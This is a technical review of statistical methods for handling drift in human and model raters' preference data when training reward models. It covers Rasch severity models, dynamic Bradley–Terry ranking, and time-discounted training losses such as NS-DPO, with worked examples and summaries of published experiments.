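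Known answers still help if a team has some. In *Modeling Temporal Crowd Work Quality with Limited Supervision*, Jung and Lease (2015) compared using all the known answers at the start with spreading some of them over a worker's later tasks. Spreading them tended to work better when there were fewer than 25 known answers.

Accuracy is a problematic measure for preferences. If 80% of raters prefer short answers, a rater who consistently prefers long ones will look inaccurate, and a method that sends work only to raters who look accurate will gradually remove that view from the data. If most raters change their minds and one doesn't, that rater's estimated accuracy falls.

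### Recent uses with language models

Researchers have recently begun to apply many-facet Rasch models to ratings of text by people and language models, though mostly without modeling drift. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) fits one model to human ratings of summaries and another to ratings by language models, giving each rater a single severity with no time term. *Rating the Raters* (2026) also estimates a severity for each rater, from ratings of hateful comments.

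*Rating the Raters* follows a tradition in which analysts treat poor fit as information about the raters or the items and don't adjust the model to remove it. On this view, a team should investigate why a rater is drifting, because a flexible random walk might hide a problem that retraining the rater could solve. A team can avoid this by reviewing a rater's work when σ_j is large, even if the model has already corrected the scores.

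*LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) comes closer to measuring drift. It tests whether severity shifts between versions of a language model used to score essays. Every judge scores every essay several times, giving a dataset of more than 100,000 scores. Human raters could hardly score this much, so their severity is harder to separate from the material they happen to receive.

A new version of a model rater changes its severity in one step, and a new rubric might do the same for human raters. A random walk adjusts too slowly to such jumps. With a weight of 0.5 on each day's scores, if severity suddenly rises by 1, the estimated rise is about 0.5 on the first day and 0.75 by the second. Estimating a separate severity for each version or rubric would capture the change at once.

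None of these three papers models severity as a random walk in the human ratings used to train a reward model, so the evidence for doing so comes mainly from educational data and simulations.

### Adapting the models to reward-model data

In an exam, several raters score the same essay, so the model can estimate its quality directly. In a labeling campaign, most responses are new and only one person may ever judge them. A team could replace the separate quality of each response with the reward model's output, r(x, y), which draws on similar responses. For scores, the model becomes

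log(P_k / P_{k−1}) = a × r(x, y) − s_jt − τ_k,

where a converts the reward model's output to the severity scale. The team could alternate between updating the severities and training the reward model with those severities in the formula.

New responses in every batch also prevent the random walk from separating changes in rater severity from changes in average response quality. Uto's model assumes that average quality stays constant, which is reasonable for essays in random order. If ten raters have known severity in March and a drift standard deviation of 0.3, and 1,000 new outputs in June are 0.5 better, the scores rise by 0.5, just as they would if the raters had become more lenient. Under the model's assumptions, ten raters becoming more lenient is much more likely than 1,000 outputs improving together, so the model would attribute about 90% of the improvement to leniency.

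Giving each batch its own average quality, with no assumption about its size, causes the opposite error. The model can then fit any shared change in ratings by moving the batch average, while it still assigns a low probability to all ten severities moving together. It would therefore attribute a shared rise in ratings to better outputs even if the raters had become more lenient. Either version needs anchor items or other links between the batches to distinguish changes in quality from changes in severity.

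Campaigns also tend to have many raters with few labels each. On the five-point scale described earlier, an estimate of one rater's severity from four scores of middling responses has a variance of about 0.27, even if the quality of each response is known exactly. That is three times the drift variance in the worked example. But with 200 raters and four scores each, the estimate of their average severity would have a variance of only about 0.001. So it makes sense to track the shared part, m_t, closely and to let a rater's estimate depart from it only when that rater has enough labels to justify it.

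Comparisons require a larger change to the model, because a rater's severity cancels when they judge both responses in one sitting. The random walk has to apply to a quantity that does not cancel, such as w_t, the extra weight that raters give to each hundred words of length. Each rater can also have a lasting deviation from w_t, similar to the random effects in the paired-comparison models that Liu and colleagues connect to differences between raters. A team could track the slope with a random walk too, applied to its logarithm so that the slope stays positive.

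A single choice is less informative than a score on a five-point scale. If the two responses in each comparison are about equally attractive and differ by 100 words, estimating w_t with a variance of 0.13 takes about 31 comparisons, even when the reward model's scores are correct. A rater who makes five comparisons a week can't supply that many, but the whole group can.

The team still has to choose which period's length weight to use when scoring new responses, just as it would with separate length coefficients for each batch. The latest weight would be a poor choice if raters now pick longer answers only because they have stopped reading to the end.

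## Bradley–Terry models in which preferences change over time

A reward model with a moving weight on length still gives each response a single underlying score. The dynamic Bradley–Terry model lets the scores themselves change:

log-odds of choosing A over B at time t = β_A(t) − β_B(t).

In the earlier example, raters preferred the shorter of two answers 70% of the time in week one and 50% in week six. A dynamic model can fit both weeks by letting the score gap between the answers shrink from 0.85 to 0.

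Only the gap between scores matters, so the scores need a reference point at every moment. Bong, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Nonparametric Estimation in the Dynamic Bradley-Terry Model*, make the scores sum to zero at each time. A response's curve then shows how the response compares with the others, and the curve doesn't change if all the responses get better or worse by the same amount.

Fitting a separate model to each week rarely works because one week has too few comparisons. In one week of the National Football League, for example, each of the 32 teams plays only one opponent, so most pairs of teams are not linked by any chain of games. The methods below all also use comparisons from other times, which makes sense only if the scores change gradually or at identifiable dates.

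### State-space models

A state-space model treats each score as a hidden quantity that can change between comparisons, much like the random walk for severity. Glicko, a rating system for competitive games, uses such a model. *A State-Space Perspective on Modelling and Inference for Online Skill Rating* (2023) relates Glicko to the Kalman filter and describes a parameter, τ, that controls how quickly skill varies. Setting τ to zero gives the ordinary Bradley–Terry model.

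*Pairwise Comparisons with Flexible Time-Dynamics* (Maystre, Kristof and Grossglauser, 2019) models each score as a Gaussian process, which allows more patterns of change than a random walk. A Gaussian process is a random curve with a covariance function that specifies how closely its values at any two times are related. One covariance function produces a constant, another produces fluctuations that return to an average, and a third allows jumps at set dates, such as the start of a season. Adding the first two gives a score that fluctuates around a constant level.

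The fitting procedure has five steps:

1. Choose a covariance function, which determines the range of plausible curves before any data arrive.
2. Replace each win or loss with an approximate numerical measurement of the scores involved, including its uncertainty.
3. Update each curve with a Kalman filter and smoother, using measurements from before and after each time.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the curves settle, which typically takes fewer than 100 rounds.
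5. Try other covariance functions and settings, and keep the one that makes the observed results most probable.

Maystre and colleagues tested the model by predicting the last 30% of results in several sports datasets, using all results up to the day before each match. In tennis, it picked the winner 71.4% of the time, compared with 68.9% for constant scores and 70.5% for Elo, which adjusts ratings after every match. In basketball, it was right 64.5% of the time, compared with 53.6% for constant scores, but Elo reached 64.4%.

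Letting scores change over time did not improve accuracy in international football, where constant and changing scores both reached 55.8%. Adding a home advantage raised accuracy to 57.9%. A labeling team could similarly gain more from including display order in the model than from letting scores change.

### Kernel smoothing

Bong and colleagues estimate the scores at time t without specifying how they change over time. They weight each comparison by how close it is to t, fit an ordinary Bradley–Terry model to the weighted wins and losses, and rank the items by their scores. They repeat this for every time of interest.

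The weights come from a kernel, a function that usually peaks at t and falls off on either side. Its bandwidth, h, sets how quickly the weights fall. With a Gaussian kernel and a bandwidth of one week, comparisons made one, two and three weeks from t get 61%, 14% and 1% of the weight of a comparison made at t.

Suppose support for the shorter answer falls steadily from 70% in week one to 50% in week six, with equal numbers of comparisons each week. The estimate for week six is 52% with a bandwidth of one week and 57% with a bandwidth of three. A wider bandwidth reduces noise but brings in more outdated judgments. In the middle of the campaign, earlier and later weeks roughly balance out, but the last week has no later weeks to offset the earlier ones, which is a problem if the goal is to estimate current preference. Discounting old comparisons exponentially, as Son and colleagues do, amounts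 to using a one-sided kernel.

The method assumes that the chance of one item beating another can't change faster than some fixed rate. Bong and colleagues choose the bandwidth by leaving out individual comparisons and checking how well the remaining ones predict them. Their error guarantee also requires all pairs of items to be compared about equally often. This fits labeling data poorly, because most pairs of responses are never compared.

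In simulations with 50 items and 50 time points, fitting a separate model at each time point placed items an average of 3.75 ranks from their true positions. Smoothing over time reduced this error to 2.29. The log-likelihood of held-out comparisons improved only from −0.56 to −0.55, so smoothing can improve the estimated rankings substantially while improving predictions only slightly. In each of five NFL seasons, the smoothed model's top ten included six to ten of the teams in Elo's top ten.

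### Spectral ranking

*Dynamic Ranking with the BTL Model* (Karlé and Tyagi, 2023) pools all the comparisons in a window around time t, with equal weight, and converts them into a random walk. From item i, the walk moves to item j with a probability proportional to j's share of wins over i. In the long run, the walk spends more of its steps at stronger items, and each item's share of the steps is its estimated strength. With only two items, if A wins 70% of the comparisons, the walk spends 70% of its steps at A. The log of 0.7/0.3 is 0.85, which is the same gap in log-strength that Bradley–Terry gives.

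Karlé and Tyagi also assume that win probabilities change at a limited rate. With T time points, the best window width grows in proportion to T^(2/3). A campaign eight times as long would use a window four times as wide, which would cover half as large a share of the campaign. The window must also contain enough comparisons to connect all the items.

In simulations, Karlé and Tyagi's method was about as accurate as kernel smoothing but faster, taking 13 seconds instead of 66 with 100 items and 150 time points. On NFL data from 2009 to 2015, the two methods gave similar rankings, but the strengths estimated by Karlé and Tyagi's method correlated better with Elo ratings.

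Tian, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *A Spectral Approach for the Dynamic Bradley-Terry Model*, use kernel weights in the random walk instead of an equally weighted window. They assume smoother curves, with no jumps or sharp bends. Over a short enough period, such a curve is almost a straight line, so the errors from comparisons just before and just after t mostly cancel. The guarantee covers times inside the campaign. At its end, there are no later comparisons to cancel the error from earlier ones.

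The method also provides confidence intervals, though they don't account for the error from smoothing. At the end of the 2017–18 basketball season, the Warriors had an estimated 51% chance of beating the Rockets, with an interval from 46% to 57%. When a new comparison arrives, a few matrix operations update the estimate exactly, without refitting the model.

Tian and colleagues predicted three seasons of professional basketball games. With a bandwidth of one season, their method had an accuracy of 63.8%, compared with 63.6% for Elo and 59.3% for the static version. It predicted only about ten more games correctly than Elo, out of 3,690. Widening the bandwidth to a season and a half reduced accuracy to 61.7%.

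### Groups and change points

In *Preference-Based Dynamic Ranking Structure Recognition*, Lu, Shi and Tian (2025) assume that items fall into groups whose members have nearly identical score curves, and that items can change groups on certain dates. The analyst supplies a list of candidate dates.

For any period between two candidate dates, the method starts from the kernel-weighted random walk. A penalty, λ, pulls similar curves together until they form groups, and an optional second fit estimates one curve per group. The method then scores different ways of dividing the campaign into periods. The score combines how badly the curves fit the results, a penalty γ₁ for each group in proportion to the length of the period, and a penalty γ₂ for each period. Dynamic programming finds the division with the lowest score without checking every combination.

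In simulations, the method found the correct number of changes in 80% to 100% of runs, depending on the setting and the amount of data. In professional basketball data from 2014 to 2019, it found two changes, at the 2015–16 trade deadline and at the end of the 2016–17 season. A labeling team could use the dates of new guidelines as candidate change points. But the method detects changes in how items are grouped, so it could miss a new rubric that moves scores without changing the groups.

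Smoothing, like a random walk, blurs a sudden change. If support for the shorter answer dropped from 70% to 50% between weeks three and four of six, smoothing with a kernel bandwidth of one week would give estimates of 64% for week three and 56% for week four.

The table compares the assumptions and guarantees of the five methods. Here m is the number of comparisons per pair, and the error rates omit logarithmic factors.

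| Method | Assumption about change | Tuning | Main guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maystre and colleagues | Set by the covariance function | Size and timescale of movements | One version finds the best approximation of its type; no error rate |
| Bong and colleagues | Win probabilities change at a limited rate | Bandwidth | Error shrinks like m^(−1/3) |
| Karlé and Tyagi | Win probabilities change at a limited rate | Window width | Error shrinks like m^(−1/3) |
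| Tian and colleagues | Score curves have no jumps or sharp bends | Bandwidth | Error shrinks like m^(−2/5) |
| Lu and colleagues | Smooth curves in distinct groups | λ, γ₁ and γ₂ | Finds the true groups and change dates with probability approaching 1 |

Halving the error takes four times as many comparisons if scores never change, about 5.7 times as many at the rate of Tian and colleagues, and eight times as many at the slower rate.

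### When the judge changes

Researchers tested these methods on teams and players, whose strength changes while the rules for deciding a winner stay the same. In a labeling campaign, the text of a response stays the same, but the judge may change. The likelihood is identical in both cases, so if a response's chance of winning falls from 70% to 50%, the data show that a log-odds gap of 0.85 has disappeared, but not whether the response got worse or raters stopped valuing what it offers.

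If the response is a saved text, such as an anchor item, a change in preference for it must come from the raters or their circumstances. If raters are comparing chatbots identified by product name, the change may also come from a developer updating its chatbot.

Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) used this reasoning in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* to study Chatbot Arena, a public website where people compare answers from two anonymous language models. They analyzed 1.26 million votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models whose versions never changed. On average, 17.1% of votes were "both are bad", and this share rose by 1.71 percentage points a month for the same pair. It also rose among returning voters, so new voters don't explain the whole increase. The increase remained after they controlled for the language, content and difficulty of prompts.

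In 2024, however, the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner showed no trend. A dynamic Bradley–Terry model fitted to those votes would probably have shown little overall movement, even though voters became harder to please. This fits the earlier finding that a person's severity cancels out when they compare two responses. But a flat average could hide changes that offset each other, for instance if voters came to prefer longer answers and the stronger model's answer was longer in only half the pairs.

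Severity can still affect the scores if a team counts a "both are bad" vote as half a win for each side. In 14 pairs that Chen and colleagues followed through both years, the share of these votes rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. If the remaining votes split 70–30 in both years, the score gap estimated with half-wins falls from 0.70 to 0.63, even though voters who pick a winner haven't changed their preferences. Fitting the model only to votes with a winner avoids this.

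### A constant reward with moving feature weights

A separate curve for every response isn't practical for a reward model, because most responses appear in only one comparison. What raters value can be tracked with far fewer curves. The constant part of the reward stays in the neural network, and a small time-varying term covers a few named features:

log-odds of choosing A = r(x, A) − r(x, B) + w(t) × (f_A − f_B).

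Here f is a feature such as length in hundreds of words, and w(t) is the change in its weight since a reference period, when w is zero. If there are several features, each has its own curve. Maystre and colleagues' model allows scores built from features with time-varying weights, although their features mostly identify teams and players. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* covers reward models and models with feature weights separately. It leaves out differences between raters because much of the statistical theory is still open, so the error rates above may not apply to models that include them.

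A team could fit the combined model as follows:

1. Choose the features and the reference period before looking at the results, and measure each feature in the same units throughout.
2. Train the reward model on all comparisons with w(t) set to zero.
3. Hold the reward model fixed and estimate w(t) for each week by logistic regression, with a penalty on changes from one week to the next.
4. Retrain the reward model with the estimated w(t) in the loss, keeping w at zero in the reference period.
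5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the curve and the reward model stop changing.

The penalty in step 3 imposes the smoothness assumption. A penalty that is too strong keeps w(t) near zero, so the reward model again averages over the whole campaign, while one that is too weak lets w(t) fit each week's noise. Testing predictions on held-out comparisons from the same weeks can help the team choose the penalty's strength. If the rubric is known to have changed in a particular week, the team can remove the penalty for that week.

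As with batch offsets, the network can still absorb some of the drift by learning to score June responses differently. Having raters judge some March pairs again in June limits this, because the network has to give those pairs the same score gap both times.

Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RSI Arena*, provide a rough, two-point version of such a curve. They had AI agents train ten language models, collected blind votes on them, then collected a second round of votes on improved versions. For each round, they fitted a Bradley–Terry model with separate weights for length, lists, headers and bold text. The length weight was 0.169 in the first round (95% interval −0.036 to 0.370) and 0.394 in the second (0.242 to 0.559).

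The increase is about 1.7 standard errors, so it could be chance, even with 795 votes in the first round and 1,096 in the second. The material also changed between rounds, and one model's median answer grew from 61 tokens to 508. Huang and colleagues also rescaled the length difference within each round, so a weight of 0.394 doesn't necessarily mean a stronger preference for each extra word.

### From a curve to a fixed signal

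The fitted model gives a different reward function for each week. Training a language model requires a single score for each response, so the team has to choose a reference period. Suppose it chooses March, when response A scores 1 point higher than response B. B is 200 words longer, and by June the weight on length has risen by 0.7 per hundred words, so A's chance of being preferred falls from 73% in March to 40% in June.

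A outscores B by 1 with the March weight, but B outscores A by 0.4 with the June weight. With the average of the two weights, A leads by 0.3. All three versions come from the same fitted model and make the same predictions for each month, so the data can't be used to choose between them.

Maystre and colleagues add a constant level to temporary fluctuations, but a team using this model still has to choose which period's standard to apply. The constant level ends up near the average for the campaign, so a team that wants the March standard has to set the length weight to its March value.

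Public leaderboards also use references, but usually only to set the level of the scores, which does not affect the ranking. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025) reports that Chatbot Arena fixed one model's score at 1,114. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026), which analyzes a French chatbot arena, sets the average rating to 1,000 and calls it "only a reference point".

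Holding one item's score constant over time has a larger effect on the shape of the curves. If raters lose interest in that item, every other item appears to improve. Huang and colleagues used NVIDIA's own version of the model the agents trained as the common reference for both rounds. Eight of the ten other models gained on it after adjustment for style. The gains can't come from a change in the reference model itself, because it stayed the same, but voters could have come to value its strengths less.

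Their style-adjusted ratings also set the weight on length to zero in both rounds. This keeps changes in raters' preference for length from affecting the ratings, but it removes any credit raters gave for length from the start, some of which may reflect useful detail. Setting only the change in this weight since March to zero keeps that credit.

The reference period needs plenty of data, because an error in its length weight affects every score. Under the same assumptions as the earlier estimate of 31 comparisons, getting the standard error of this weight down to 0.1 requires about 400 comparisons. That many are easier to collect if the reference period lasts several weeks, which works as long as raters didn't change much during it.

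## Down-weighting and discarding older comparisons

A team can train a single reward model with no time term and give older comparisons less influence on it. This is cruder than tracking how the weight on a feature changes, but the team doesn't have to guess which features raters have begun to judge differently.

### Weights in the training loss

The ordinary loss counts every comparison equally. Exponential discounting multiplies each term by a power of the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1:

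L(θ) = −Σ_i γ^(k_i) × log σ(r_θ(x_i, y_c,i) − r_θ(x_i, y_r,i)).

Here k_i is the age of comparison i in time steps, so the newest comparisons have age 0 and weight 1. A sliding window gives weight 1 to comparisons up to a chosen age and weight 0 to older ones. The rest of the training procedure stays the same.

It helps to convert γ into a half-life, the number of steps it takes for a comparison's weight to halve, which is log 0.5 / log γ. The half-life is 6.6 steps for γ = 0.9, 13.5 for γ = 0.95 and 69 for γ = 0.99. With γ = 0.95, that is about three months if a step is a week and two weeks if a step is a day. A team that switches from weekly to daily steps must raise γ from 0.95 to about 0.993 to keep the same half-life.

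Down-weighting makes the estimates noisier, and the effective sample size measures by how much:

n_eff = (Σ w_i)² / Σ w_i²,

where w_i is the weight of comparison i. A weighted average of n comparisons is about as noisy as an ordinary average of n_eff comparisons. With equal weights, n_eff is simply n, and with a sliding window it is the number of comparisons inside the window. With discounting in a long, steady campaign, it is the number of comparisons per step times (1 + γ)/(1 − γ). That is 39 steps' worth of data for γ = 0.95, 19 for γ = 0.9 and only 3 for γ = 0.5. If a team collects 100 comparisons in each of 100 steps and sets γ to 0.95, its 10,000 comparisons have an effective sample size of about 3,850.

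### Staler labels or fewer labels

Suppose again that support for the shorter of two answers falls steadily from 70% in week one to 50% in week six, and the team collects 100 comparisons a week. The table shows how accurately the team can estimate week-six support using different weights. The total error combines the standard error with the error from older labels.

| Weights | Expected estimate | Effective sample size | Standard error (points) | Total error (points) |
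|---|---|---|---|---|
| All six weeks equally | 60.0% | 600 | 2.0 | 10.2 |
| γ = 0.8 per week | 57.5% | 526 | 2.2 | 7.8 |
| γ = 0.5 per week | 53.6% | 291 | 2.9 | 4.7 |
| Last two weeks only | 52.0% | 200 | 3.5 | 4.1 |
| Week six only | 50.0% | 100 | 5.0 | 5.0 |

The best choice depends on how much data there is. With 1,000 comparisons a week, using only week six gives an error of 1.6 points, the lowest of any row. With 10 a week, its error is 16 points, and even ignoring the drift does better, with an error of 12.

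The choice between a window and discounting also depends on how preferences changed. If support dropped suddenly from 70% to 50% between weeks three and four, a window covering the last three weeks contains no outdated labels, while discounting with γ = 0.5 still gives 11% of the total weight to the first three weeks. A window therefore suits a change with a known date, such as a new rubric. Discounting is a reasonable choice when the change is gradual or nobody knows when it happened.

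This assumes that the target is the week-six preference. If week one is the fixed standard instead, the estimate from the last two weeks is off by 18 points, compared with 10 for the equally weighted estimate.

### The NS-DPO method

Son and colleagues added discounting to direct preference optimization in 2024 and revised their analysis in 2025. They call the method NS-DPO, for non-stationary direct preference optimization. It scores responses in the same way as ordinary DPO, and its loss is

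L(θ) = −Σ_i γ^(T − t_i − 1) × log σ(h_i),

where T is the current time step, t_i is the step in which the rater made comparison i, and h_i is the chosen response's score minus the rejected one's. The newest training comparisons come from step T − 1 and have a weight of 1. Son and colleagues start from the dynamic Bradley–Terry model but estimate the scores only for time T. The method therefore produces one current model and no record of how preferences moved.

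During training, each comparison affects the model in proportion to γ^(T − t_i − 1) × σ(−h_i). The second factor is large when the model prefers the wrong response. With γ = 0.95, a comparison that is 27 steps old has a quarter of the weight of a new one. If the model gets the old comparison wrong by 2 points, the product of the two factors is 0.22. The product is 0.27 for a new comparison that the model already gets right by 1 point, so the new comparison has more influence.

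For the theory, Son and colleagues assume that a response's score is a weighted sum of d known features. The weights that describe preferences at step t form a vector θ_t, which may change in any way as long as the total movement stays within a drift budget, B_T:

Σ_t ‖θ_{t+1} − θ_t‖ ≤ B_T.

Ten small changes use as much of the budget as one change ten times the size. The theory also requires a minimum number of comparisons in every step, and a reference model whose responses vary in all the features. The recommended discount factor is

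γ = 1 − √(B_T / (dT)).

With no drift, γ is 1 and the method becomes ordinary DPO. More drift lowers γ, and a longer campaign with the same total drift raises it. Adding features also raises γ, because estimating more weights takes more data. The formula requires B_T, which is rarely known. If a team wants to model current preferences, it could instead try several values of γ and keep the one that best predicts held-out recent comparisons.

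The main theorem limits the regret, which is the average reward that the trained model loses compared with the best model for the preferences at time T. Part of the regret comes from having a finite number of noisy labels (the learning error) and part from labels that reflect earlier preferences (the tracking error). Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the bound for n comparisons is

regret ≤ d × √B_T × n^(−1/4).

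The bound for NS-DPO shrinks as n^(−1/4), where n is the number of comparisons, while the bound for standard methods that assume unchanging preferences shrinks as n^(−1/2). Halving the bound therefore takes 16 times as many comparisons with NS-DPO and four times as many with standard methods. Son and colleagues point out that an earlier version of DPO, designed for labels with a known rate of random errors, also has a rate of n^(−1/4).

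If preferences keep drifting at a steady pace, the bound doesn't shrink as n grows, because n can grow only if the campaign gets longer, and a longer campaign also increases B_T. The analysis also covers only models that are linear in fixed features, so the evidence for full language models has to come from experiments.

### Experiments with simulated drift

The first experiment uses an artificial problem with eight features, 16 possible responses, and 20 comparisons at each of 100 time steps. Preferences depend on only four of the features for the first 33 steps, shift gradually to the other four over the next 33, and then stay fixed. Son and colleagues tested each method on 100 new comparisons from step 101 and averaged the results over ten runs.

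Ordinary DPO was the least accurate. NS-DPO's accuracy stayed above 80% for values of γ from 0.5 to 0.97, and it began to behave like ordinary DPO only at higher values. The weights move a total of about 3.14 in this simulation, so the formula gives a recommended γ of about 0.94, which is within the 0.5 to 0.97 range.

A sliding window worked best at about 33 steps, roughly the length of the final stable period. Wider windows included conflicting labels and performed worse. The 33-step window eventually became about as accurate as NS-DPO but needed more training steps, and a 10-step window was slower still. Son and colleagues attribute NS-DPO's advantage to the older comparisons, which discounting keeps at a low weight and a window discards. The larger benefit may be that discounting is less sensitive to a poorly chosen setting. This might not hold for larger models, because with γ = 0.5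 the effective sample size is only 60 comparisons, which may be enough to estimate eight weights but is very small for a language model.

The other experiments used a 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. One simulated a gradual change in public opinion, using survey answers from different countries. The first third of the time steps used American preferences, the last third used German, Japanese or Brazilian ones, and the middle third blended the two. Son and colleagues kept only responses whose support differed by at least 20 percentage points between the two countries. With γ = 0.95, NS-DPO predicted more than 60% of the newest preferences correctly, while methods that ignored time reached about 55%.

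This experiment also included tDPO, a simple alternative that adds the time step to the prompt and leaves the loss unchanged. The model could in principle learn from the time steps that preferences at step 90 differ from those at step 10, but tDPO did about as well as ordinary DPO. This may be because the test prompts belong to step 101, which never appears in the training data. The model would have to extrapolate a trend from the earlier steps, and nothing in the loss trains it to do that.

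In a second experiment, Son and colleagues simulated a sudden change in preferences. They took 10,000 pairs of responses from UltraFeedback, a public dataset, and had one reward model, PairRM, label the early pairs and another, ArmoRM, label the later ones. They varied when the switch came (step 51, 66 or 81 out of 100) and the share of pairs on which the two labelers disagreed (50% to 100%). When the labelers disagreed on most pairs and the switch came late, ordinary DPO learned the old preferences. NS-DPO stayed above 50% accuracy throughout, and its lead reached 20 points in the sudden-change experiments.

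The weights explain most of this result. If the switch comes at step 81, the new labeler supplies only 20% of the comparisons, but with γ = 0.95 those comparisons have about 65% of the total weight, so they outweigh the old ones. The same γ would fail if the switch came so late that only the last ten steps had new labels. Those labels would have about 40% of the weight, and NS-DPO would still mostly learn the old preferences.

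The third language-model dataset consists of conversations in which users often ask for something harmful. Early labels favored the response with the higher ArmoRM score for helpfulness, and later labels favored the one with the higher score for safety. For a sudden switch at step t_cp, Son and colleagues set γ to 1 − log(100)/(100 − t_cp). This formula uses the date of the switch, which a team dealing with unexplained drift wouldn't know. For a switch at step 81, γ is 0.76 and every comparison from before the switch has less than 1% of the weight of a new one, so the method works almost like a window that starts at the correct date. NS-DPO's lead over ordinary DPO and a related method, IPO, grew as the switch moved closer to the present.

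In a gradual version, the labels followed helpfulness for the first third of the campaign and safety for the last third, and the weight was meant to shift steadily from one to the other in between. NS-DPO beat ordinary DPO by more than 10 points, although the margin depended on γ.

When ArmoRM labeled all the UltraFeedback pairs, so preferences didn't drift, NS-DPO matched ordinary DPO. Son and colleagues conclude that the method is safe to use even when a team doesn't know whether preferences have changed. The result is encouraging, but it comes from one large dataset. With γ = 0.95, the effective sample size falls from 10,000 to about 3,850, which makes a simple average 1.6 times as noisy. A test set of 500 pairs could easily miss a small loss of accuracy, and the loss would probably be larger in a campaign with only a few hundred comparisons.

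### Following the newest labels

In these experiments, Son and colleagues simulated drift by replacing one labeler or population with another, so no person changed their mind. They always counted the newest labels as correct. The results are good evidence that discounting older labels tracks current preference when the change is large, but no evidence that it recovers a stable preference from raters who have become tired or careless.

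In the UltraFeedback experiment, when the two labelers disagree on every pair, a model that agrees with the new labeler 80% of the time agrees with the old one only 20% of the time. If the early labels had come from careful raters and the late ones from raters taking shortcuts, the same model, trained the same way, would have been a failure.

Son and colleagues mention that the method could target a time other than the present by discounting comparisons from before and after that time. A team that uses March as its fixed standard could give March comparisons full weight and earlier and later ones less, much as kernel smoothing does. But then the reward model would learn mostly from responses by the March version of the language model and might judge the June version's responses poorly.

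### Stale labels and stale outputs

An old comparison has a stale label if raters would now choose differently between the same two responses. It has stale outputs if raters would still make the same choice but the current language model no longer writes responses like these. Discounting old comparisons treats both problems alike, but stale outputs are mainly a reason to collect new comparisons, and little reason to discard the old ones.

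Meta collected comparisons for Llama 2 in weekly batches to keep the compared outputs current, but it kept the earlier batches. According to *Llama 2*, Meta trained its final helpfulness reward model on all of its helpfulness comparisons, mixed with safety data and public datasets. The public datasets contained responses from other models, and Meta saw no sign that they did harm. The reward model's accuracy was still improving as Meta added more data.

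Meta did run into trouble in another stage of training when it used only recent responses. The chat model generated several responses to each prompt, and Meta trained it on the one with the highest reward score. For the third version of the model, Meta used only responses from the second. The new version was better overall but worse at some tasks, such as writing rhyming poems. Meta then included the best responses from all earlier versions, which it says fixed the problem, though it gives no figures. These were training examples rather than human comparisons, but keeping only recent comparisons could similarly remove the only examples of a rare skill.

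*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports that, in each of six training rounds, Meta trained the reward model on all available preference data but used only the latest batches for DPO. This is possibly because DPO directly changes the probabilities of the responses in each pair, so it may gain little from responses the current model would hardly ever write. A reward model can still learn from those responses what raters consider a good answer.

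Less is public about later Llama models. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of how developers align language models, describes the Llama 4 model card as vague about how Meta selects its data. But Nie and colleagues describe a similar mix of old and new data in their 2026 account of Meta's chat characters. They train their reward models on the consolidated comparisons, and for each new chat model they build a new set of high-scoring responses to recent user conversations.

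In all three accounts, the problem seems more likely to be outdated outputs than outdated labels. If raters had changed their minds about the old pairs, keeping those pairs would have taught the reward models outdated preferences.

Having raters rejudge a random sample of old pairs can show which problem a team has. If the verdicts mostly stay the same, the team should keep the old comparisons and add new ones on current outputs. If they change in a consistent direction, the new verdicts can replace some of the stale labels.

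Discounting old comparisons may improve accuracy on recent ones whether the old labels are stale or only the outputs have changed. Accuracy on the rejudged old pairs is more useful for telling these cases apart. If only the outputs have changed, discounting should leave accuracy on these pairs unchanged or reduce it. If discounting improves it, the old labels are probably stale.

### Weights that don't depend on age

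Age is only a rough indication of whether a comparison is still useful. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (Driss, Frick and colleagues, 2026) uses a small set of trusted comparisons to learn a weight for each training comparison. Every weight starts at 1. The method trains a model, calculates how a small increase in each weight would have changed the model's loss on the trusted set, and lowers the weights whose increase would have raised that loss. It then repeats this with the new weights.

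In one test, the training data were 155,577 votes from a public chatbot-comparison site, and the trusted set contained 6,796 comparisons in science, mathematics and coding. The learned weights reduced the loss on unseen comparisons like those in the trusted set by 15%, to 0.578. The unweighted loss was therefore about 0.68, barely better than the 0.69 of a model that gives both responses equal probability. The best competing method, which keeps only the most useful examples, reached 0.619.

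Driss and colleagues also learn a formula that predicts a comparison's weight from its content, so new comparisons can be weighted as they arrive. They designed the method for noisy and mismatched data, and its use against rater drift is still speculative. It is attractive for this purpose because the trusted set defines the target. With a trusted set labeled in March, the method would favor comparisons that agree with the March standard, whatever their date, while labels from June would shift it toward current preference. The formula would need the rater or batch as an input to pick up differences between raters or batches.

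### Selective forgetting

Discounting by age also weakens old evidence about preferences that have not changed. For example, raters may come to prefer longer answers but still care about factual accuracy as much as before. *PEARL* (Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy, 2026) proposes a way to forget only what is out of date.

The system chooses one of several chatbot responses for a user and receives the user's rating of that response only. A small reward model predicts the ratings, and the system tracks how certain it is about different combinations of features. Normally, each new rating makes it more certain about the features involved, and that certainty never decreases. If the user's preferences then change, the system may keep choosing what the user used to like and rarely try anything else.

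PEARL allows uncertainty to grow back after a surprising error, in four steps:

1. Compare the user's rating with the prediction. Both are on a scale from 0 to 1.
2. If the error is larger than the running average of this user's errors, and that average is above 0.05, increase the uncertainty along the features of the response. The increase is proportional to the squared error and can't take the uncertainty above its starting level.
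3. Update the running average, giving 70% of the weight to the latest error.
4. When choosing the next response, favor uncertain options more strongly for users with a high average error.

Suppose a user's average error is 0.1 and the next prediction is off by 0.5. That error is well above the average, so uncertainty grows, and the average rises to 0.38. A later error of 0.3 would no longer increase uncertainty, although the higher average would still make the system more likely to try other kinds of responses.

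The system represents each user and response with 128 features. If preferences change along only 5 of the 128 directions in this feature space, and the system is about equally certain in all of them, uniform forgetting adds about 25 times as much uncertainty as necessary.

Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy tested PEARL on PRISM, the dataset of chatbot ratings. After initial training, they reversed the ratings of half the users, so that these users' favorite responses became their least favorite. The table shows the average reward after ten passes through the data.

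| Method | Average reward |
|---|---|
| PEARL | 0.641 |
| Reset all uncertainty when errors are high | 0.621 |
| PEARL without step 2 | 0.616 |
| Discount of 0.999 per rating | 0.614 |
| Always choose the highest prediction | 0.601 |
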